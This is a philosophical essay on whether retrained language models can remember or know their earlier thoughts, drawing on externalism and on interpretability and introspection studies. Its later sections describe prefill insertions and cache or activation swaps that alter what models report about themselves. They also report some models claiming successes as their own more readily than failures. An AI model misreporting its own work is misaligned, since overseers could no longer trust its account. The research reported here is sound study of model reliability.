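Suppose a shipping company runs a ferry called the *Skua*. A developer trains a model on years of timetables, news reports and passengers' reviews that mention the ferry. The company then scraps it and gives its name to a sister ship of the same design, without telling anyone. People go on writing about "the *Skua*", but they now mean the second ship. The developer retrains the model on the new text. At t1, before the retraining, the model answers a passenger's question and thinks that the *Skua* is slow in rough weather. At t2, after the retraining, someone asks the model what it used to think about the *Skua*.

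The case resembles one of Evans's, which Cappelen and Dever retell. A young man nicknamed "Turnip" leaves his village. Years later a stranger settles there, and the old villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first "Turnip" still refers to the man who left, but it comes to refer to the stranger as the villagers learn more about him.

Retraining a model on text about the second ferry may not make that ferry the dominant source. Developers often retrain models on far less text than they used the first time, so the retrained model may resemble Oscar on his first morning on Twin Earth, when his word "water" still meant water. But the amount of text is not the only factor, because Evans held that some information counts for more than other information.

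Cappelen and Dever also think that what counts as dominant depends on what interpreters care about. Their guiding principle is that we should interpret a system in the way that gives us the most knowledge. Passengers planning a crossing would learn more from the model by taking its word "*Skua*" to refer to the ship now in service, whereas a historian might learn more by taking it to refer to the old one. If so, the word's reference could change because people began to use the model differently, even if nobody changed the model's weights.

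Cappelen and Dever describe several other cases in which it is unclear whether a system keeps its reference. In one, a network learns to recognise Pacific black ducks, and a second program then uses a description of eider ducks to adjust the network's weights until it recognises eiders. The network's reports may now be about eiders. In another, a program trained to detect cancer keeps adjusting its categories until its diagnoses often differ from those of the doctors who labelled its first examples. It may have become better at finding cancer, or it may now be tracking something else. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer until people settle on a way of interpreting these systems.

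The same could be true of the ferry. Mandelkern and Linzen accept that a model may belong to many speech communities at once, which might make its words' reference indeterminate, though they say the same plausibly applies to people on a smaller scale. If "*Skua*" refers to neither ship in particular at t2, the model does not know at t2 what it used to think. But this would not show that it was ignorant at t1, when all the text about the ferry concerned a single ship.

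### What an answer leaves behind

Burge's first condition is that the system had an earlier thought with a definite content. In the example, we assume that the model thought about the first ferry at t1, so it meets this condition.

The second condition is that the earlier thought helps to cause the later recollection. When Oscar thinks that water is wet, the thinking leaves a trace in his brain, but a language model's weights don't change when it answers a question in ordinary use. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers add memory to such systems, describes models as starting each call with a fresh context, so that continuity "must be reconstructed rather than carried forward".

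The weights at t2 therefore contain no trace of what the model thought about the ferry on a particular afternoon. The retraining text came from passengers and journalists, and the model's answer did not influence it. If the model says at t2, "I used to think that the *Skua* was slow", it may be right, but only as Oscar would be if he had forgotten his thought and guessed it. A developer could save a transcript of the conversation and include it in the retraining text. The thought at t1 would then help shape the weights, but only through written words, much as Oscar's thought might influence his later beliefs through a diary entry.

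A system that changed its weights while answering could meet the second condition directly. It might also meet the third condition, that the causal link retains the thought's content, depending on what the weight changes preserved.

This makes a model a poor subject for Boghossian's argument. Suppose it knew at t1 what it was thinking. At t2 it no longer knows, although it is working as its designers intended. A patient under certain sedatives can likewise chat with a nurse and later remember nothing, and nobody concludes that she didn't know what she was thinking during the conversation. Boghossian could say that the drug made her memory fail, but he could not say this about the model, since nothing interfered with it. If such a model can know its thoughts at all, premise (1) is false of it, because it can lose knowledge without forgetting anything in the narrow sense.

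That leaves the model's standing beliefs, such as the belief that the *Skua* carries forty cars. If it has any, it has them between conversations as well as during them, and the weights are the obvious place to look. Burge's account also covers retained beliefs, so the same conditions apply. The model must have had the belief before retraining, and its present state must descend from that earlier state and get its content from it.

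### Facts that vanish and come back

Further training often makes a network much worse at what it could do before, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. But a model that stops giving an old answer may still have the information. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, using facts about invented people so that they could control exactly what their model had learned.

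Researchers first trained a small model on statements about 100,000 people, including each person's birthday, university and employer, and then taught it to answer questions about them. When they next trained it on 20,000 new people, its accuracy on the original people fell from nearly 100% to about 10% within the first 150 steps.

To test whether the model still held the old facts, they briefly retrained it on questions about half of the original people and tested it on the other half. The second half's birthdays can't be inferred from the first half's, so this retraining could not have taught the model the test answers. Even so, after the 150 steps the model answered nearly all the test questions correctly. At the end of the last stage, when its ordinary accuracy was only about 20%, the same procedure still brought back 96%. The model had kept most of the facts but had stopped using them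 to answer questions.

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*, explain how this can happen, using a simplified network that stores facts as pairs. Each pair consists of a key, which represents the subject and the question, and a value, which is the answer. They write the key for fact *i* as

k_i = √α μ + √(1 − α) e_i

where μ is a part that all the keys share and e_i is a part peculiar to that fact. The number α, between 0 and 1, sets how much the keys have in common. When the network learns a new fact, training also changes its internal state for each old fact, in proportion to the overlap between the two keys. The peculiar parts hardly overlap, so the overlap between any two different keys is close to α. To a first approximation, the new facts therefore push the states for all the old facts in the same direction and by the same amount.

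If most of the new answers are of one kind, this common shift makes the network favour answers of that kind, and it stops giving the old ones. The differences between the old facts survive because their states have moved together. The shift can also reverse. The network rescales each state to a fixed length, so a large common part shrinks the part that distinguishes one fact from another. Once the network has learned the new facts individually, its answers depend on those distinguishing parts, so training reduces the shift. Many of the old answers then return without further training on the old facts. Meanwhile, small changes specific to each fact accumulate and slowly do permanent damage.

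Palit and colleagues found the same collapse, recovery and slow erosion in a larger network trained on invented biographies. They also tested OLMo 2 1B, a language model already trained on ordinary text, by training it on new facts about different subjects from those of the facts it could already recall. Recall of the old facts collapsed, then partly recovered when the new facts were arbitrary details about invented people, but never recovered when they concerned real products and their manufacturers. In both cases, the researchers could restore most of the old facts by removing a single direction from the change in each weight matrix, while removing a random direction of the same size had no effect. They note that they tried only one model trained on ordinary text, and that the two kinds of new facts differed in several ways.

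These results bear on Boghossian's choice between forgetting and never having known. When its recall is at its lowest, a network can fail to produce a fact that it learned and still stores. Someone who saw only its answers could not tell whether it had lost the fact, lost access to it or never learned it. On Bernecker's later view, much the same happens to Oscar, who loses access to a fact without losing the fact itself.

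The experiments are less informative about the ferry, because the new facts concerned new people and products, and no old name came to refer to something new. The simplified network suggests what might happen if one did. Suppose the first *Skua* had a captain called Moss and the second has a captain called Reid. The question "Who is the captain of the *Skua*?" has the same key before and after the change, so the overlap is 1 instead of α. Learning about Reid would then directly change the state that used to produce "Moss", and changes specific to a fact are the ones that do lasting damage.

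But if both ships carry forty cars, the model already predicts the new sentence correctly, so training on it would barely change the weights, including those that encode the old belief. Retraining therefore most easily preserves beliefs about facts that two look-alikes share, but for those beliefs it is also hardest to say which ship the belief is about.

### Comparing features before and after

Some researchers look inside the network for what survives retraining. They try to break its activity down into features, which are patterns that tend to appear with particular kinds of text, such as refusals or false statements. One tool for this, the crosscoder, builds a single list of features for two versions of a model and estimates how strongly each version represents each feature. A feature that appears only in the retrained version looks like one the retraining added.

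Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, found that this appearance can mislead. They compared Google's Gemma 2 2B with a version that Google had trained further to hold conversations. For each feature, the crosscoder learns a direction for the original model, d_base, and another for the chat model, d_chat. The researchers compare the lengths of the two directions with the following score:

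Δ = ½ × (1 + (‖d_chat‖ − ‖d_base‖) / max(‖d_chat‖, ‖d_base‖))

A score near 0 means that only the original model seems to have the feature, a score near ½ that both have it about equally, and a score near 1 that only the chat model has it. The standard crosscoder put 3,176 features in the last group. But its training penalizes long directions, so it may shrink the original model's direction to zero even if the feature is weakly present there. It may also represent the same activity in the original model by combining other features.

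Minder and colleagues therefore checked how well each supposedly new feature could account for activity in the original model, and found that many of the features were already there. A crosscoder trained with a different rule mislabelled far fewer features as new. It also found features that did seem specific to the chat model, including some connected with false information, personal questions and different reasons for refusing a request.

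Such comparisons can also err in the other direction, making two versions look more alike than they are. According to *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026), existing crosscoders are not sensitive enough to pick up the subtle changes that narrow retraining produces. The features also depend partly on chance. *Neighbor Crowding Predicts Feature Stability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which researchers ran a similar tool twice on Llama 3 8B from different random starting points, and the two runs shared only 30% of their features. If a researcher finds a "*Skua*" feature before retraining and no match afterwards, the model may have lost it, or the tool may have divided up the activity differently.

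### The same weights with a different history

Even a perfect comparison of features would not settle what the retrained model is thinking about. Crosscoders compare what philosophers call the vehicle of a mental state, which is whatever physically carries it, rather than its content. *Architecture-Dependent Causal Transfer of Activation States Across Large Language Models* (2026) uses this distinction to limit what one can conclude from moving internal states between models. According to *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), two models may arrange their internal states similarly without being sensitive to the same property of their input.

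The ferry example shows how the same vehicle could have different contents. In one possible history, the company secretly replaces the ship, while in another it keeps the old ship in service. The ships are so alike that people write exactly the same sentences in both histories. In both, the developer trains and retrains a model on those sentences, using the same settings and random numbers.

| History | Original text is about | Retraining text is about | Weights after retraining |
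|---|---|---|---|
| The company replaces the ship | The first ferry | The second ferry | W |
| The company keeps the ship | The first ferry | The first ferry | W |

The weights are identical in both histories, so every feature is identical too. If the company keeps the ship, an externalist will naturally say that the model still thinks about the first ferry. If the company replaces it, externalists can disagree. A follower of Burge could say that the model's older beliefs are still about the first ferry, because they descend from text about it. A presentist would say that they are now about the second ferry. Inspecting the weights could not show which of them is right, because W is the same either way.

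Burge's third condition has the same problem here as it did with Oscar's brain. If the original text had been about the second ferry, the weights would still have been W, so any difference in content would have to come from the origin of the sentences.

Studies of weights can still help rule out preservation. If retraining had destroyed everything the original text about the *Skua* contributed to the weights, and nothing derived from that contribution had replaced it, no belief about the first ferry could have survived.

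Researchers could also give the two ships different captains, crews and timetables, and test whether the model keeps the facts about each ship separate. Suppose the retrained model names Reid as captain of the *Skua*. If removing one direction from the change in its weights made the model name Moss again, and also restored the rest of the first ship's crew and its old timetable, the model would seem to have kept two separate sets of information under one name. As with the American's beliefs about chicory, that would support concept addition, while a mixture of facts about the two ships would count against it.

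### What a retrained model can report about itself

To know what it used to think, a model must keep the old belief and also be able to report that it once had it. Several experiments test whether models can describe their own present behaviour, but these experiments don't cover the past.

An early study, *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024), asked models to predict their own answers. For example, a model might be asked what the second letter of its reply would be if it were given the start of a particular sentence to complete. After training on such questions, Meta's Llama 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on the same facts about Llama, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better than Llama predicted it. The researchers took this as evidence that a model has some access to itself that an outside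 observer lacks.

They then changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with no questions about what GPT-4o itself would say. On new questions where its answers had changed, its self-predictions matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7%.

A model that relied on a stored description of itself would have tended to predict its old behaviour. Binder and colleagues suggest that models may instead simulate themselves, by working out internally what they would reply and then reporting some property of that reply. Such a prediction would resemble Burge's self-verifying judgements in that it would draw on the disposition it describes, and so would change when the disposition changed. The resemblance is loose, because a model can simulate itself wrongly, and the models in these tests were wrong more often than right.

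If models do predict themselves this way, the method would work poorly as memory. If someone asked the retrained GPT-4o what it would have replied before the retraining, it would simulate its current self, get its new reply, and might wrongly report that as the old one, much as Oscar might look at a glass of twater and infer what he used to think. The 21.7% doesn't measure memory either, since nobody asked the model about its earlier behaviour. The ability was also narrow, since models failed when their replies were long, for example when they had to predict the sentiment of a film review they would write.

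More recent work examines when a model becomes able to describe what training has instilled in it. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) extended a method from 2025 by training Alibaba's Qwen3 models to make choices on behalf of 100 fictitious characters. One of them, Gregor Samsa, had to choose between washing machines that differed in five attributes, such as noise and price. The researchers gave each character random weightings for these attributes but showed the model only pairs of options and the correct choices. In a separate context, they asked the model to state how much each attribute mattered.

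The largest model, with 32 billion weights, learned to choose well long before it could describe its choices accurately. At one point in training, its choices already had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but only about 0.25 with its own descriptions of those choices. Later, the correlations had risen to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to describe its preferences. The smaller Qwen3 models also learned to choose well but did not learn to describe their choices accurately when the researchers trained every layer.

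Atkinson and colleagues also asked whether the accurate descriptions came from the same source as the choices. They trained 32 pairs of models, each pair on a new character, so that both models chose well but only one described its preferences accurately. They then measured how much each part of the added weights contributed to choosing and to describing. The average similarity between the two patterns of contribution was 0.34 in the accurate models and 0.08 in the others. This suggests that an accurate model uses some of the same internal states for both tasks, rather than giving the right description by chance.

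For a standing preference, this is some evidence of the causal link that Burge's second condition requires. It also shows that a model can act on a preference that it cannot yet report, so a missing report is poor evidence that the preference is missing. But the reports here concern preferences the model has now. To test memory, researchers would have to train a model to have one preference, replace it with another and then ask about the first. A correct answer, if they could rule out guessing, would suggest that the retrained weights still held a usable record of the earlier preference. A correct answer would show less in the ferry case, because the model would answer "I used to think that the *Skua* was slow" whichever ship the name now referred to.

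## What records in a model's context keep

A language model's weights keep no trace of what it thought during a particular conversation, but someone may have recorded the conversation and may place the record in the model's context after retraining. The record could be text, saved internal states, or vectors in a searchable store. Whether the record plays the role Burge gives memory depends on what it keeps and how the retrained model uses it. As before, this assumes that the model has thoughts whose content depends partly on its surroundings.

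### Text, saved states and vectors

Developers keep transcripts of past conversations, and some models write notes for later use. When a program puts a transcript or a note into the context, the model processes it like any other text.

Saved states take more explaining. A model takes in text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes each token through many layers. In each layer the token has a list of numbers, h, that reflects the token and what came before it. Leaving out some details, a layer then works as follows:

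1. It multiplies h by three tables of weights to get a query, q = W_Q h, a key, k = W_K h, and a value, v = W_V h.
2. It multiplies the newest token's query by the key of every token so far. The larger the product q · k, the more that token counts.
3. It adds up the values of all these tokens in proportion to how much each counts, and uses the sum to work out the newest token's list for the next layer.
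4. The program saves the new key and value, because later tokens will need them.

The saved keys and values are called the key-value cache. Without it, the program would have to recompute them for the whole text each time the model produced a token.

The cache depends only on the text, x, and the weights, W, so we can write it as f_W(x). If the program deletes the cache, it can recompute the same numbers from the text, apart from small rounding differences. People can't restore an earlier state this way. Reading an old diary, for example, does not return Oscar's brain to the state it was in when he wrote it. After retraining changes the weights to W′, the model can't recompute the old cache either, because processing the transcript now produces f_W′(x), and only a saved copy of the old cache still contains f_W(x).

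In a searchable store, a network called an encoder turns each passage into a vector, a list of numbers, so that passages on similar subjects get similar vectors. The encoder also turns each question into a vector, and a program fetches the passages whose vectors are closest to it. The store usually keeps the text of each passage with its vector, and the language model works from that text.

### A note about endive

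Suppose an American grocery chain uses a model trained on American text to plan its recipes. The model writes a note for later, "Endive is too bitter for the spring salad." At this point, its word "endive" means the leaf that Britons call chicory. A British company then buys the chain, and a developer retrains the model on British cookery until it uses "endive" as Britons do, for a different leaf. Someone puts the old note into the model's context and asks what it used to think about endive. The model replies, "I thought that endive was too bitter for the spring salad."

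Retraining has not changed what "endive" means in the note, so a historian who wanted to know which leaf the chain had left out of its salad would be right to look up American usage. But the reply is a new use of the word. If it takes its content from the note, it is about the right leaf and is true. Presentists would expect it to take its content from the model's present usage, which would make it false because it would be about the wrong leaf.

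Readers often defer to writers, which favours the first interpretation. Suppose the note also mentions a supplier called Pellow, whose name appears nowhere in the retraining text. The retrained model has no other use for the name, so if it can use the name to refer to anyone, it presumably refers to that supplier. "Endive" is different because the model already has its own use for the word. An American who reads in an old English letter that the corn failed may tell a friend that the maize harvest failed. He wants to pass on what the writer thought, but he gets it wrong because English writers used "corn" for wheat and other grain. His willingness to defer doesn't help, since he doesn't know that the writer used the word differently.

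Notes may therefore preserve unfamiliar names better than everyday words, which is unfortunate because a reader is far more likely to ask about an unfamiliar name.

The model's reply is less clear than the American's remark about maize, because the model repeats the writer's word. We could ask it which leaf it meant. If it described the leaf that Britons call endive, it would have misread its own note. One of Goldberg's interpretive guidelines favours the old content when Oscar means to report a particular event from memory. The model is also reporting a particular event, but from a note, so the guideline may not apply.

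If the note gave prices in dollars, the retrained model might infer that the writer was American and interpret "endive" accordingly, provided it retained the American usage. Such clues would also help with Burge's third condition, that a different earlier thought would have led to a correspondingly different recollection. Without them, a British model might have written the same sentence about the other leaf, and the retrained model would then have given the same reply. If the British note had included prices in pounds, the retrained model might have interpreted the sentence differently. But using prices to identify the leaf requires inference, and preservative memory isn't supposed to.

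The model could also avoid the risk of error by quoting itself: "I wrote 'endive is too bitter for the spring salad'." This is true whatever "endive" now means. But it reports only the model's words, and someone can know which words they wrote without knowing what they meant by them.

### A transcript with nothing missing

Suppose the chain had saved every word of the conversation and the whole transcript fit in the context. In one sense the model would have forgotten nothing, because it could repeat any sentence exactly, which Oscar could not do after several years. But it might still be wrong about which leaf it had in mind.

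If "S forgets nothing" means only that no word is missing, premise (2) of the memory argument is true of this model. But premise (1) is then false, because the model could have known at t1 what it was thinking and not know it at t2, even with every word intact. Boghossian could reply that a model that has lost the content has not remembered everything, but then a complete record would not establish premise (2).

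A better answer for a defender of premise (1) is that a transcript isn't the model's memory. A woman may have forgotten her whole childhood even if she can look it up in a complete diary. So the transcript is a counterexample only if a record in the context is more like memory than like a diary.

A transcript also omits a good deal. It contains what the model wrote, while most of the processing behind those words left no text.

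### Old states and old vectors after retraining

A saved cache is more plausibly a memory, because it contains states from the processing itself. If the model had a thought about endive while writing the note, that thought could affect a later answer through these states, without the model rereading the note.

But a retrained model may be unable to use the saved keys and values. It would have to match new queries against old keys, so the product in step 2 becomes (W_Q′ h′) · (W_K h), where h′ is the newest token's list in the retrained network. The original training adjusted queries and keys to work together, and retraining may have changed the queries while the saved keys stayed the same. If retraining changed the weights only slightly, the old cache might still work fairly well. After heavier retraining, the model might draw on the wrong tokens or get values that its later layers cannot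 use. A network with more layers or longer lists could not load the old cache. The simple remedy is to discard the cache and process the transcript again, but then the model is working from text rather than from the saved keys and values.

If someone loaded the old cache into the retrained model anyway and it worked, the model would resemble Oscar at t2 more closely than a model reading a note does, because states left by the old thinking would be acting on a thinker whose concepts had changed. Burge could say that the resulting recollection was about the American leaf, and Ludlow could say that it was about the British one.

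Researchers could test part of this by giving one copy of the retrained model the old cache, having another copy process the same transcript from scratch, and asking both to describe the leaf. If only the first copy described the right leaf, the cache would have preserved something that the transcript alone did not.

Old vectors are even less useful if someone retrains the encoder. Suppose the old encoder gave both the endive note and a question about it the vector (1, 0). A common measure of similarity multiplies the matching numbers and adds the results, which here gives 1 × 1 + 0 × 0 = 1. If retraining rotates every vector by 90 degrees, the question becomes (0, 1), and its similarity to the stored vector falls to 1 × 0 + 0 × 1 = 0. The new encoder would also give the note the vector (0, 1), so the search works again once someone has run every passage through it. Developers rebuild a store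 when they change the encoder because distances between old and new vectors mean little.

Rebuilding the store does not restore the old meaning of "endive", though. A British cook might ask whether chicory would suit the spring salad. The note is about that leaf, but a program whose encoder was trained on British recipes might not fetch it, because the note uses the word "endive". If the cook asked about endive, the program would fetch the note, even though it is about a different leaf from the one the cook means.

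The encoder is often a separate network, so retraining the language model doesn't necessarily affect the stored vectors. Either way, the vectors only help the model find a passage, which has the same problems as any other text.

| Record | What it keeps | What uses it after retraining | How the old thought affects the new one | Does it retain the old content? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text | The words | The new weights | Through the words | Only if the model's word takes its content from the note, or clues identify the leaf |
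| Saved states | Keys and values from the old weights | The new weights, if the old states still fit | Directly | Perhaps, if Burge is right about memory |
| Vectors | A position for each passage in the store | A search program, usually after rebuilding | Through the passage | Not by themselves |

### Whether models recognise their own words

Burge also requires the earlier thinking to be the thinker's own. People who remember a thought rarely have to ask whose it was. But a model's context may include text from users, documents and other models, and whoever controls the context can insert words into the model's side of the conversation (called a prefill).

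In *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether models detect inserted text that is presented as their own. They wrote 1,527 simple questions, such as whether the model preferred indie or blockbuster games, asked each one in seven wordings, and kept those on which a model always made the same choice. They then inserted text favouring the other option and asked the model whether any of its earlier words had come from someone else. Claude Opus 4.5 detected between 9% and 35% of these insertions, depending on the kind, and never disowned its own words. With the most helpful prompting they tried, it detected 95% of insertions into its reasoning. Warning models in advance also improved detection, but made them more likely to disown their own words.

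Models often returned to their usual preference without reporting anything wrong. Across the models, detecting an insertion was almost unrelated to resisting it, and the two seemed to depend on different cues. When Wang and colleagues had another model reword the inserted reasoning, Anthropic's models detected it better but did not resist it more consistently.

Wang and colleagues conclude that the models were relying partly on superficial cues instead of "a deep notion of self-authorship". In transcripts of programming work, GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini were more likely to claim successful attempts as their own than failed ones. Claude Opus 4.6 disowned nearly all such work, including most of its own successes. In one case, Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned hidden formatting tags that the testing software had accidentally added to another model's messages.

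A man might likewise spot a forged entry in his diary from the handwriting, without remembering what he did that day. And if his handwriting had changed, he might take a genuine entry for a forgery. Retraining can change a model's style and preferences, so a retrained model might not recognize its old words as its own. The study leaves this open. When testing Claude models on longer transcripts, the researchers excluded turns by other Claude models, which would have been the closest thing to words from an earlier version.

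Models may also respond differently to their own text without reporting that it is theirs. G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, had five models answer the same 20 prompts and then read one another's answers. Each model predicted the next token more confidently when reading its own answers than when reading any other model's. The version of Llama 3.1 70B from before its conversational training read the same texts and showed almost no extra confidence on the later version's answers. So the confidence a model shows on its own text does not automatically extend to text from another version of it. But this was an earlier version reading a later one, and versions without conversational training may lack the ability to respond differently even to their own text.

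When a model judges whether it wrote a text, the text's position in the context can matter more than who wrote it. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Where Is the "Self" of a Large Language Model?*, showed 25 open models the same message as the model's own, as the user's, and as an instruction from the system. In 13 of the models, the internal states set the message apart when it was in the model's own position. When asked, seven of these 13 also identified the message in that position as their own, and none of the other 12 did. Alibaba's Qwen3.8-27B gave a probability of 0.77 to having written a message in its own position and at most 0.07 to having written the same message elsewhere, regardless of who had actually written it.

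Li and colleagues then changed the internal states along the few directions that carried the difference. This made all six edited models deny having written messages in their own position. The opposite change made the models more likely to claim to have written a user's message, though only slightly in some.

This internal difference resembles how reasoners, on Burge's account, mark an earlier step as their own. In these models, however, a message's place in the conversation marks it as the model's own. A retrained model that worked the same way would treat its predecessor's messages as its own, which seems right if the two models are the same thinker. It would also treat a forged message in the same place as its own.

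### Changing a model's past intention

Models might also recognise their words by consulting what they were about to say. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026, first published by Anthropic in 2025), Lindsey gave Claude models a sentence and asked what word came to mind. He inserted a random word, such as "bread", in place of the model's own answer, then asked whether the model had meant to say it. The models usually said that it was an accident.

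Next, Lindsey added a pattern of activity associated with "bread" to the model's internal states for the original sentence. The model then called the word an accident less often, and made up a reason for having thought of it. Lindsey tested 50 pairs of sentences and words, and compared the results with adding no pattern or adding the pattern for an unrelated word. In Claude Opus 4.1, the pattern had the strongest effect when added slightly past the middle layer, and adding it only after the inserted word did not have a similar effect. Opus 4 and 4.1 showed the strongest effect of the models tested, and many others showed a weaker one.

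Lindsey infers that some models check an answer against "cached computations" from earlier in the conversation, rather than only working out afresh what they would have said. This puzzled a reader of the LessWrong summary of *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, who had thought that a model generates each turn entirely separately. The program can store the earlier states or compute them again, and the model gets the same numbers either way unless retraining has changed its weights.

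The altered model seems to recall an intention it never had, like a person with a false memory from hypnosis, so Burge's first condition is not met. The experiment still suggests that such reports can depend on earlier internal states, as real memories must.

G. and Lindsey came closer to tampering with a memory directly. They paired open requests, such as to think of a food and explain why it was interesting, with specific ones, such as to describe haggis. Llama 3.1 70B had to answer one request from a pair and then say whether someone else had written the beginning of its answer. Before it gave this verdict, they replaced the saved keys and values for the user's request with those for the other request in the pair.

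When the model had answered the open request freely, swapping in the states for the haggis request made it wrongly report an insertion. This worked in all eight subject areas, though not always at the same moment. When the researchers had inserted "Haggis is" into an answer to the open request, the same swap made the model report those words as its own. In the five areas where they ran this second test, the probability the model gave to an insertion fell from between 0.56 and 0.99 to 0.16 in one area and below 0.01 in the others. The swap could work even after the model had finished its answer, so the verdict changed although every word in the conversation stayed the same.

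Different saved states led the model to report a different past, which is the kind of dependence that Burge's third condition requires. G. and Lindsey interpret the states as a record of what the model intended to talk about. But the states belonged to the user's request, so the swap may have changed only what the model took the request to be. If the request now seemed to be about haggis, an answer beginning "Haggis is" would look natural whatever the model had intended. Lindsey guarded against a similar problem in his own experiment by checking whether the model could still copy out the original sentence.

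Neither experiment shows that models are good at this. Lindsey calls their introspective abilities "quite unreliable" in most of his tests. In one test, when asked directly whether anyone had injected a thought, Opus 4.1 detected the injection in 18% of 50 trials. *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) describes the evidence as showing limited, context-dependent awareness, and mentions other work suggesting that researchers can alter a model's internal states in ways it cannot reliably report. To remember an earlier thought, a model would also need to get its content right. When others repeated the injection tests on large open models, the models could sometimes tell that something was unusual but not what it was, and they often guessed common words such as "apple".

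These studies also used the same weights throughout and examined states from the same conversation. They suggest that a saved state can act as a short-term memory in an unchanged model, but they don't show that the state would keep its content if the model were retrained.

### Memory or testimony

A retrained model that reads its old note about endive is somewhat like a person reading a letter. Burge's early comparison of communication with memory suggests that this similarity need not matter much. He defends relying on other people by appeal to his Acceptance Principle, which says roughly that people may believe what others tell them unless they have reason not to. As the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises his argument, words are a sign of thought, thought is a sign of a rational source, and people can rely on a rational source to present the truth.

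If the principle extends to models, the retrained model is entitled to believe its note without checking how accurate its notes have been. But it still has to understand the note. It could be entitled to accept the sentence "Endive is too bitter" but still take it to be about the wrong leaf. On Burge's account, Oscar doesn't face this problem when he remembers, because his recollection already has its content.

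Anne Bezuidenhout's 1998 paper *Is verbal communication a purely preservative process?* criticises Burge's comparison and rejects his arguments about both communication and the memory used in deduction. She has also developed a theory of communication on which what a speaker conveys depends more on context than traditional accounts allow. On a theory like that, listeners often have to work out what a speaker means, even when they understand perfectly. This fits the retrained model well, since it needed the prices in dollars to tell which leaf the note was about, but it fits memory less well, since the student in the middle of her proof has no message to interpret.

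Pollock wrote in 2023 that most philosophers still assume that in successful testimony the hearer comes to know exactly what the speaker said, and suggested looking for alternatives. One possibility is to require only that the hearer's thought be similar to the speaker's. That might be enough for planning a salad, since both leaves are bitter. It would not be enough for the model to know what it used to think, because its earlier thought was about only one of them.

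Burge first argued that a hearer's warrant for believing testimony does not rest on perception, because it can survive a failure to perceive the speaker's words correctly. He later decided that it survives only because people presume that perception is generally very reliable. A model can't misperceive a note, because it gets the exact tokens, but it does presume that nobody has altered them. Claude Opus 4.5 missed most of the insertions in the main tests, so this presumption is risky. A note in the context is therefore closer to testimony than to memory, even if the model wrote it.

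Saved states are closer to memory, partly because a cache is useful only to the network that produced it, or to one that still works in much the same way, whereas any person or model can read the note about endive. If models have thoughts at all, it seems reasonable to call the cache a kind of working memory while the weights stay the same.

An old cache in a retrained model is harder to classify, because it is unclear whether the thinker is still the same. Derek Parfit and Sydney Shoemaker used the term "quasi-memory" for a state just like a memory except that the original experience may have been someone else's. They hoped to use it to explain, without circularity, what makes someone the same person over time. Burge objects that only a creature with a mind could have quasi-memories, and that having a mind requires genuine memory. If he is right, loading the old cache could not by itself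 make the retrained model the thinker that wrote the note, because the cache could give the model a memory only if it were already that thinker.
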